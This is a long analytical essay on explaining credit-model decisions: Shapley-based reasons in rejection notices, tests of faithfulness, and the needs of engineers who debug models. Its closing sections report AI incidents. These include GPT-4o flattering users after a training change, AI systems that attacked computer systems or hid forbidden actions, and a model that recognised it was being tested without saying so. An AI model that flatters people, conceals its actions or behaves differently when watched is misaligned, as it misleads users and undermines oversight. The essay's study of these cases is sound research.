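A factor's share of the score gap is different from the information it adds about whether someone will default, which Sudjianto and Burakov measure separately. Suppose that 10% of applicants with a certain payment history, file age and so on will default. The lender then learns how one of them uses credit cards, and the estimate for that applicant rises to 20%. The odds of default have risen from 1/9 (0.10/0.90) to 1/4 (0.20/0.80), which is 2.25 times as high. The natural logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81, measures the information that card use adds once the lender knows everything else.

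The two quantities can differ because inputs overlap. Suppose a model uses two fields that record the same missed payment. Either field adds nothing once the lender knows the other. But the explanation still has to account for the whole score gap, so each field may receive half of what the missed payment contributed. In the simulation, instalment debt looked quite informative on its own, with a value of 0.68 on the researchers' scale, which compares defaulters with non-defaulters. It added only 0.01 once the rest of the record was known.

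The quantities also use different comparisons. For the applicant in the table, card use added 1.05 to the log-odds of default given everything else in their record, so it was a strong warning sign. But it contributed only −0.07 to the gap between their score and the random sample's, because people in the sample used their cards about as heavily.

An input's contribution to the score gap describes the model and the chosen references, while the information it adds describes borrowers. The notice has to describe the model, since the comments require the factors that the lender actually scored. An engineer who wants to know whether the model could do without an input needs something closer to the added information. The notice can rank contributions correctly without ranking inputs by how useful they are.

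### Groups, ranks and phrases

The lender still has to turn the contributions into something an applicant can read. Nair and colleagues combined their ten inputs into five groups because several measured almost the same thing. For the applicant at 29.4%, the inquiries group contributed 36% of the difference and the credit age group 59%. But the grouped figures don't show which input was responsible. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a lender can't tell from a large contribution by revolving credit whether to write "high utilization", "high balance" or "low limit".

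The lender can add up the contributions of the individual inputs in a group, or it can switch the whole group at once and apply the formula to groups. The two methods don't always give the same answer. Suppose two measures of late payment and one measure of debt add 6 to the log-odds, but only when all three are bad. Under the first method, each input gets 2, so the late-payment group gets 4 and debt gets 2. Under the second, the late-payment measures count as one factor, so there are only two factors and each gets 3. If another factor contributes 2.5, debt ranks below it under the first method and above it under the second.

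The lending company Upstart says in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* that it uses SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, and adds up the individual values within predefined groups. Adding them up isn't necessarily wrong, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sums can't in general replace group values. A lender that validated the group method and then used the sums would make an error.

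Ranking discards the sizes of the contributions and every factor below the last place on the list. It can also make a trivial factor look important. In the Wells Fargo example, credit age and inquiries account for almost 96% of the difference, balances for 3.9% and utilization for 0.5%. The researchers list only two reasons, but a lender that always gives four would tell this applicant that utilization was a principal reason for the rejection, which is hard to defend as accurate.

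The last step, finding a phrase for each group, is where pressure for an auditor's approval is easiest to see. FICO (2013), whose scores many US lenders use, published a list of standard reason statements. It said it had considered the concerns of the Federal Reserve and the OCC in writing them, and it believed the agencies were "likely to be satisfied". The list is old, but it is direct evidence that a company worded its reasons with regulators in mind.

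That doesn't make the phrases unfaithful. One of them, "Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown", is true whether the applicant paid late last month or the date is missing. It doesn't distinguish between the two, which would matter a lot to an engineer looking for a data fault. Upstart describes a more informative approach. If an applicant didn't provide their savings and this counted against them, the notice refers to a "lack of information" about savings instead of just "savings". This is the company's own description of its product, without test results, but it suggests that a notice can become more faithful while remaining acceptable.

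Phrases can also mislead about direction. Some on FICO's list give a direction, such as "Amount owed on accounts is too high", but others don't, such as "Length of time accounts have been established". The applicant in the table above had an account more than 24 years old, yet the age of their file counted against them by 0.40 and would have been the second reason in the notice. Sudjianto and Burakov had built a rule into the simulation that made older files riskier for people who use their cards heavily, so this isn't evidence that real lenders penalise long histories. If the lender wrote "length of credit history", the applicant would almost certainly think theirs was too short, and if it picked a standard phrase containing "too short", the notice would be false.

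Upstart says it checks for this by comparing the applicant's values with the direction in the phrase, and changes the phrase if, for example, low balances were the problem. The check seems worthwhile wherever a model can learn such reversals. Leaving out the direction is legally safer, since the comments allow it, but doesn't help the applicant.

### Explanation or advice?

Applicants often read the reasons as advice. Barocas and colleagues argue that this works only under assumptions that lenders and researchers rarely state. They compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, such as "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved the loan". They see principal reasons mainly as a justification, because these are the factors that counted most against the applicant. A counterfactual explanation is meant to guide the applicant to a better result next time, so it may leave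 out the factor that dominated the decision if the applicant can't easily change it. In the worst case, someone whom a model rejected largely because of their race might hear only about their income.

Both kinds of explanation assume that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment, which the model may also use. If they wait for a raise instead, both inputs improve, and a smaller increase in income may be enough. A notice that lists only income leaves out this difference.

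Choosing reasons also requires comparing inputs that use different units. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different reasons, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes are for that person to make. This objection applies most clearly to counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Baseline Shapley largely avoids it by measuring every input's effect in log-odds. But a reference applicant at the 75th percentile still depends on how the inputs are distributed in the lender's data.

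The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay just to increase their length of employment. To tailor its advice to each applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues think collecting all this would do more harm than good.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, but lenders retrain their models, so an applicant can do what the notice suggests and still fail under the new version. It also assumes that increasing a favourable factor always helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, in which case waiting could hurt. The last assumption is that the model only approves or rejects applicants, but lenders also set interest rates. If a lender tells someone how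 to qualify for a loan, it can choose which rate to base the advice on, perhaps the one that earns it the most.

Lenders can make some of these assumptions true by changing the model. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should always meet basic expectations. For example, more late payments should never lower the estimated risk. In their simulation, a network constrained in this way ranked new customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that held for real portfolios, a lender could get simpler reasons that were no less faithful, because the model itself would be simpler.

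When the assumptions fail, a notice can still describe the decision accurately, but it isn't reliable advice. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also discuss giving applicants many alternative explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, but warn that this could let someone reconstruct the model. That risk is smaller with an auditor who must keep the details confidential. If the lender handed over the model, its rule for choosing references, its groups and its list of phrases, the auditor could regenerate the reasons for a sample of rejected applications and check them against the notices.

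## How accurate are the reasons when they are tested?

In January 2025, four months before it withdrew its circulars on complex models, the CFPB published findings from its examinations of car lenders. Some of the lenders' credit models used more than a thousand variables. According to *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the lenders had not validated that their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

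Examiners found that the lenders hadn't properly checked their reasons, but this doesn't mean the reasons were wrong. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders, and it uses the plural even when a finding may concern only one. It also didn't say which tests would count as validation. Still, the auditor demanded accuracy as well as tidy paperwork, so the pressure to get the auditor's approval should have made the notices more faithful, provided the tests were sound.

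### The FinRegLab tests

Blattner and Spiess ran the main public test of such methods with FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and reported it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The test is getting old, since its credit-bureau records cover 2009 to 2017 and its tools are those that companies offered by 2023.

The researchers trained several models to predict default. These included a logistic regression, which works much like a scorecard, and two complex models with hundreds of inputs, a neural network and a model made of many decision trees. An imaginary lender rejected anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 10%. The researchers drew 3,000 people at random from those the tree model would reject. Five companies then named four "drivers" for each person, the inputs most responsible for the rejection, and the researchers did the same with four open-source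 tools.

Six of the nine tools used SHAP, the family of Shapley methods described earlier. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one applicant and takes the explanation from the simple model. Four of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by their signed Shapley values, so they picked the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two ranked by absolute size, so they could pick an input that strongly lowered the risk, and a notice giving that input as a reason for rejection would be false.

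In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers matched each rejected applicant with another whose values on the four drivers were as similar as possible, then checked whether the model rejected the match too. If it often accepted the matches, something other than the four drivers must have affected its decisions. In the perturbation test, they changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour where they could and measured how far the predicted risk fell. As a benchmark, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random. The table gives average results for the complex models.

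| Source of the drivers | Lookalikes the model accepted | Change in predicted chance of default | Applicants who then won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP (four tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

On complex models, LIME was barely better than picking inputs at random. The two SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size fell between LIME and the best tools on the first test, with 15% to 24% of lookalikes accepted. They used the same family of software as the best tools and differed mainly in how they sorted its output, so one careless setting could make a lender's notices much less accurate.

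Improving the drivers named by even the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved. But a reason can be true without being enough to reverse a decision. Many applicants were far above the 10% cutoff, the researchers kept every change within the range seen in the data, and changing four inputs out of hundreds has a limited effect. In a separate task, companies looked for a set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. These sets averaged 62 changes for the tree model and 137 for the neural network. In models like these, the four inputs that contribute most to a rejection may still account for only a small part of it.

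The 4% figure probably makes the SHAP tools look more accurate than they are, because people who match on four inputs usually match on related ones too. Suppose a model relies on late payments on bank cards, but a tool names late payments on store cards instead. The lookalikes would mostly have late payments on both, so the model would reject them and the wrong driver would pass the test. The perturbation test is better at catching this mistake. For each driver, Blattner and Spiess also changed the input most closely correlated with it. Changing the raw SHAP drivers always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated inputs did. For LIME's drivers, this was true only 56% of the time.

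Neither test can establish that a tool found the right four drivers, because the researchers had no independent record of the true reasons. They could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks. They also couldn't test how lenders turn drivers into phrases, because the credit bureau had masked the descriptions of some inputs. This is a serious gap for the drift hypothesis, since any wish to please an examiner is easiest to see in the choice of phrases. LIME's poor results don't fill that gap, because they come from the method and not from such a wish.

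### Newer tests

A simulation can supply the missing ground truth about borrowers. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, described earlier, replacing the trained model with the true formula for default risk seldom changed the leading reason. This suggests that the model had learned the right relationships fairly well. It is weaker evidence about whether the explanation method is sound, because they applied the same method to both.

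FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), based on discussions with large banks, also describes some routine checks that banks now use to validate their reasons. Some companies used to build a simpler "proxy" model that imitated the complex one, and then explained the proxy instead. FinRegLab says these explanations are now widely recognised as too inaccurate and that lenders shouldn't use them for notices.

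FinRegLab describes a perturbation test that changes whole groups of inputs. For each reason in a test notice, the bank replaces all the inputs behind it with the values of an applicant chosen at random from among the best applicants. It then scores the altered application and checks whether the predicted risk has fallen and the reason has moved down the list. Taking all of a group's values from one real person avoids impossible combinations within that group.

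Checking that the reason has dropped down the list is a weak test. In FinRegLab's example, four late-payment inputs contribute a total of 0.7 and produce the applicant's first reason, "too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts". After the bank swaps in a record with no late payments, the contributions fall to zero and the reason disappears. But Baseline Shapley gives zero to any input whose value matches the reference applicant's. If the reference applicant also has no late payments, the reason will disappear however the model uses late payments. The fall in predicted risk is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the explanation method.

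FinRegLab also suggests repeating the swap for reasons that ranked too low to appear in the notice, to see whether any would have helped the applicant more. This would catch the problem from the previous section, where a notice leaves out two factors that count only in combination, even though correcting either one would help the applicant most. The bank would then have two correct calculations that give different principal reasons.

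FinRegLab concedes that the method doesn't provide perfect ground truth, and it doesn't report how often banks' reasons pass the test. The framework is therefore evidence that a workable test exists and that some large banks take validation seriously, but it isn't evidence that their notices are accurate.

### Three measures of faithfulness

The bank's two calculations disagree because they measure different things. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness, each with its own assumption about what an explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues used three of them to prove that such measures can rank explanations in opposite orders.

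*Infidelity* treats an explanation's numbers as predictions. If an explanation gives late payments a contribution of 3, then removing the late payments should lower the model's score by 3. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *x* is the applicant's record, *s* is the model's score in favour of the decision, and *I* is a change to the record drawn from a chosen set. The symbol *φ* is the explanation's list of contributions, and *φ*ᵀ*I* is the predicted change in score. A lower value is better.

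*Sufficiency* tests whether the named inputs can support the decision by themselves. The tester removes all other inputs and measures how far the score falls. A small fall is better. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the decision depended on the named inputs. The tester removes only those inputs and again measures the fall, but here a large fall is better.

The proof uses a model with four inputs, each present or absent. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first input lowers it by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations, called A, B and C here. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on each explanation's top two inputs.

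| Explanation | Contributions of inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, so its infidelity is zero. But A is the worst on sufficiency, because the score falls by 19, to 1, when only inputs 1 and 2 are present. B does best on sufficiency because inputs 2 and 3 alone still give a score of 7. C does best on comprehensiveness because removing inputs 3 and 4 leaves only inputs 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.

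Shanklin and colleagues built this model to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But the model isn't bizarre, since adding an input never lowers its score.

The FinRegLab results, which use real credit records, show a similar reversal. The nearest-neighbour test resembles sufficiency, and the perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness. In the nearest-neighbour test, the logistic regression accepted 9% of lookalikes when raw SHAP chose the drivers and 18% when LIME did, so SHAP looks more faithful. In the perturbation test, improving the drivers LIME chose won approval for 16% of applicants, against 9% for raw SHAP, which favours LIME. These are averages over only a few tools, some of which did much better than others. Still, if the two tests can disagree about a logistic regression, a lender can't expect them to agree about more complex models.

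Some researchers have tried to resolve this by testing the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes scoring each measure by how likely it is to prefer the more faithful of two explanations. This requires knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful, which is difficult. Shanklin and colleagues note that the study compared faithful explanations with random ones, a test that can rule out a useless measure but can't be used to choose between A, B and C.

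### When explanation tools disagree

Lenders also have to choose among tools that give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into it in their daily work.

Blattner and Spiess measured this disagreement in lending. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two tools shared an average of only 0.74 of their four drivers. Two raw SHAP tools shared 1.79, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since one tool may name late payments over 60 days and another late payments over 90. When the researchers grouped inputs by the kind of information they contain, as a lender would for a notice, the overlap between raw SHAP tools rose to 2.25 out of 4, which would still leave almost half the reasons different.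 With broader groups, based only on the type of loan, any two tools shared 3.51 on average, but there were only four such groups, so a high overlap was almost certain.

Newer studies find the same mixture of agreement and conflict. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs to a credit-risk model by overall importance and shared eight of their top ten. But home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on another set of credit data. All three agreed on the effects of the loan's size and duration, but not on the effect of the borrower's age. LIME and one version of SHAP showed middle-to-higher ages lowering the model's output, while the other version showed almost no effect. That disagreement would matter to a lender because the law limits the use of age.

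Agreement between explanation tools is some evidence that they are right, but tools that share a method also share its mistakes, and a developer can produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, with a setting that adjusts the amount of disagreement.

### How much choice does a lender have?

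A lender picks the tool, the reference applicants, the groups and the test. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes two ways to exploit such freedom. A company can alter the model or its data to get the explanation it wants, or it can leave the model alone and use the choices involved in explaining it to its advantage. The second takes less effort and is harder to spot, because each explanation may be calculated correctly.

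The choice of test offers the same opportunity. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) warns that evaluators who use only a few measures risk biased results, especially if those measures work in similar ways. In an extreme case, Shanklin and colleagues worked out, for a different purpose, which measure of faithfulness corresponds to the Wells Fargo procedure described in the previous section. Their measure looks at what happens to the applicant's score when groups of factors switch to the reference applicant's values. A notice rates well if the score falls most when the group contains many of the factors the notice names. With suitable weights, the procedure always chooses the notice that rates highest. A lender that validated the procedure with this measure would learn nothing, because the result would always be perfect.

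Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting can narrow the choice of measure, based on the question the explanation answers, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

A notice lists reasons without numbers, so infidelity can be applied only to the calculations behind it. The ban on leaving out a principal reason gives some support to a sufficiency-style test. If the model accepts many people who match the applicant on every listed reason, the notice has probably missed something important. The aim of helping applicants find errors favours a test more like comprehensiveness, since applicants gain most from checking the entries that would change the result. A careful lender should therefore run both kinds of test and investigate cases where they conflict.

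A lender's freedom to choose its test also has limits, because some explanations fail whichever test it picks. On the complex models, LIME did worse than raw SHAP on both FinRegLab tests, and a lender that used LIME would struggle to find a respectable measure on which LIME came out ahead. Cases are harder to judge when two decent methods each win on one test. An examiner reading the lender's validation report should then want to know whether the lender chose its test before or after seeing the results.

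## What does an engineer need from an explanation?

An engineer can't choose a test that makes an explanation look good as easily as a lender can, because the engineer will change something and see what happens. An explanation passes the *engineer's test* if a reader can use it to predict the effect of a change to the model, its data or its code, and if the resulting repair also works on cases nobody examined while looking for the fault. New cases matter because old ones are easy to fix by hand. If a model wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, adding a special rule for that applicant ends the complaint without fixing the fault.

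A faithful explanation can fail this test if it is too coarse, and an explanation that covers only a tiny part of the mechanism can pass if that part is the one that broke. The test also resolves some of the disagreement between measures of faithfulness for an engineer, because the right measure depends on the change they plan to make. For example, an engineer who wants to drop an input from a model should find out what the model does without it.

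Engineers may well be the main users of explanation tools. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most of the tools these organisations used served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, rather than the people affected by the models' decisions. The study is old, and a tool's popularity is only weak evidence that it works.

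### The missing balances

In this invented example, a bank buys credit records from two credit bureaus. In March, one bureau starts leaving the balance blank for some card accounts, and the bank's code turns each blank into zero. The code then counts how many of the past 24 months each applicant had a card balance above zero. Applicants with blank balances get a count of zero, so the model treats them as people who never use credit cards and rejects many of them. The rejection notices give the reason "insufficient revolving history".

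That reason accurately describes the model's scoring, in which revolving history counted most against these applicants. But it is wrong about the applicants, some of whom have used cards for years. As with the blank opening date, a better explanation method wouldn't help, because it would use the same false zero.

The engineer first needs to know whom the fault affects. Suppose 2,000 of April's applicants have a count of zero. Of these, 1,400 really don't use cards and 600 have blank balances, all from the same bureau and all since March. The engineer also needs the code path from the bureau's file to the model to find the line that fills in the zero.

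The engineer can then predict that if the bank replaces the blanks with the real balances, the scores of the 600 should change and those of the 1,400 should not. To test this, the engineer reruns the model on all 2,000 applications with the real balances. Suppose 410 of the 600 now pass, 190 still fail for other reasons, and none of the 1,400 scores changes. That result is good evidence for the explanation. If the 600 scores had hardly changed, the blanks would have been a real bug but not the reason for the rejections. The engineer should then run the corrected code on May's applications, which were not used in the search.

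Suppose the bank's training data also contains blanks read as zeros, in the same proportions as in April. If 12% of the real non-users default, and only 4% of the card users with blank balances do, the mixed group defaults at 9.6%. The model will have learned roughly that rate for everyone with a count of zero. Correcting the code fixes the card users' scores, but the model still underestimates the risk of the real non-users until the bank retrains it. After retraining, some applicants whose own records were always correct will get worse scores. An engineer who knew only about the error in the live code might mistake this for a new bug.

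### Do explanation tools find faults?

In the example, the engineer had reason to suspect the balances. Explanation tools would be more valuable if they could point to faults that nobody suspects, but the evidence on this is mostly discouraging.

Much of the early testing used image models and *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change a lot. Some methods passed this test, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation was among the methods that failed. Its maps stayed much the same and still outlined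 the object in the picture, as a simple edge detector would, so an engineer couldn't have used them to tell a trained model from one with random weights.

Passing that check is only a minimum requirement. A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), came closer to an engineer's real problem. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers planted such patterns in image data, confirmed that their models relied on them, and tried three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, methods that test for a named concept, and methods that rank training examples by their influence. None was effective when the user didn't already know which pattern to look for, especially if the pattern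 was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted pattern when it didn't. The missing balances are also hard to see, because a false zero looks exactly like a real one.

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of reference cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the latter a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

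Suppose, for example, that a model uses only income and scores an applicant 10 points below the average. A complete method has to give income a contribution of −10, because no other input can share the gap. It gives −10 whether a small raise would increase the applicant's score, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The gap depends partly on how the model scores other people, while the effect of a raise depends on how it scores incomes close to the applicant's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. For any two kinds of behaviour an engineer might want to tell apart, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct two models that differ in this way near the applicant but for which the method gives the same contribution.

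Suppose the engineer uses the contribution to judge whether a model responds to an input. The engineer has some chance of saying yes when the model does respond, and some chance of saying no when it doesn't. The theorem shows that if each chance has to hold for every model the engineer might face, the two can't add up to more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem requires that the input can take any value in a range around the applicant's, and that some reference cases lie outside the range the engineer wants to test. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in the chosen way near the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and attribution works well for them. Models made of decision trees don't meet it as written either, because their output moves in steps,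 though a similar argument might apply. A constraint like the earlier one on late payments also helps, because the engineer then knows the direction of the effect, though not its size.

A worst-case theorem could still be irrelevant to the models people train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (one about credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded each network's output. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the network was unusually sensitive to that input. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but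 on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

This looks like the opposite of the FinRegLab results, where SHAP did much better than LIME on complex credit models. The size of the change to the input probably explains at least some of the difference. FinRegLab's researchers could change an input a lot in the applicant's favour, and SHAP is better suited to large changes than small ones because it compares an applicant with distant references. If so, an engineer needs to know which change they have in mind before they can pick a good tool.

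Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to a 5% change in any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of catching a real reaction. The guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change. For a credit model, 20,000 runs take little compute. But the engineer still has to decide which inputs to vary, and varying the wrong one would not have revealed the blank balances, however many times the model was run.

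A newer paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns what happens after a repair. It proves in Lean that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it ranks every input). Suppose a bank trains the same type of model twice on data that includes both card balances and the share of the credit limit in use. One version may rely mainly on balances and the other on the share of the limit, although both predict equally well. The ranking must then either change between versions or be wrong about at least one of them. Leaving the two inputs tied avoids this problem.

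The effect can be large. For a common kind of tree model, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1/(1−ρ²) between the contributions of two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other, though a version of the formula adjusted to experiments gives a somewhat different ratio. So if the bank corrects its balances, retrains the model and sees revolving history drop from first place to fourth, the correction may not be the reason. The engineer would do better to retrain several times with and without the correction and compare the decisions.

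### Two post-mortems

Software companies have long written *post-mortems*, reports on what broke, why, and how they fixed it. Some AI developers now publish post-mortems too, and these are the closest public examples of explanations written to help engineers fix problems.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. In its post-mortem, the company attributed this to three separate faults, which The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists. Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. All three faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models, so, as with the missing balances, an engineer could have studied which words in a prompt influenced Claude's answer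 without finding the cause.

Each diagnosis led to a particular fix, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives the dates. On 2 September Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration that had corrupted outputs. On 4 September it corrected the routing and reversed a change that had triggered a compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. (A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip.) But on 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, the company found that one of the faults also affected another model, Opus 3. It had identified the cause correctly but not yet every affected model. Applying a known fix also took time. The corrected routing reached Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, only on 18 September, the day after Anthropic marked the incident as resolved.

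The post-mortem also contains a statement for worried customers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, in which Anthropic denies that it ever lowers the quality of its models to cope with demand. Outsiders can't easily check that denial, though they could check whether the odd characters had gone.

OpenAI's post-mortem on ChatGPT has more detail about training but is less certain about the cause. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised steps such as "refining core training techniques", from which an engineer can predict very little. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the second,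 longer explanation to a good post-mortem of an outage.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the relevant stage of training works. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

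An engineer could test this explanation by training the model again with everything in the update except the ratings. If the explanation is right, the retrained model should be less sycophantic. OpenAI reports no such experiment and calls its account an early assessment. It withdrew the whole update at once, which showed that something in the update was at fault but not which part.

OpenAI's explanation of why it missed the problem is better supported. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Engineers can act directly on this explanation by adding a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI said it was doing. The test would be useful even if the thumbs ratings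 turned out to be harmless.

### Inside large models

Both companies could undo a recent change without knowing what had happened inside the neural network. That won't work if a fault has been there from the start, or if nobody knows which change introduced it.

Researchers can sometimes trace a narrow fault to its cause inside the model. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model often gave the wrong letter instead of refusing. The researchers traced this to attention, the part of the network that controls which earlier words it draws on. Signs of harm in the text interacted with an internal signal associated with refusal, and together they steered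 attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that signal raised accuracy to 93%.

This is much stronger evidence than a convincing story, because the researchers used their explanation to choose a change and the change had the expected effect. But the 93% was measured on the same 129 questions, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. A developer also wouldn't want to ship this change, because it makes the model more helpful to people who announce bad intentions, when a plain refusal would be better.

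Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain whole models by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they interact. Nobody has done this for a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team reported a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

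One of the more practical tools turns a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models. The first receives a list of numbers recording the internal state of the model under study and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

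Even so, the tool has found things that engineers wanted to know. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which seems essential given how the tool is trained. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its live monitoring on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. For now, such a description is best used as a lead that an engineer follows up by changing something and watching the result.

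Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main job and 2% to 4% remain mysterious. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, finding the cause of a fault should become easier, but an engineer would still have to work out which neurons were responsible and what else altering them would change.

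An engineer can also repair a model without explaining it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as violating privacy. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to do better. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. With enough computing power, an engineer might prefer such trial and error to a long search for the mechanism.

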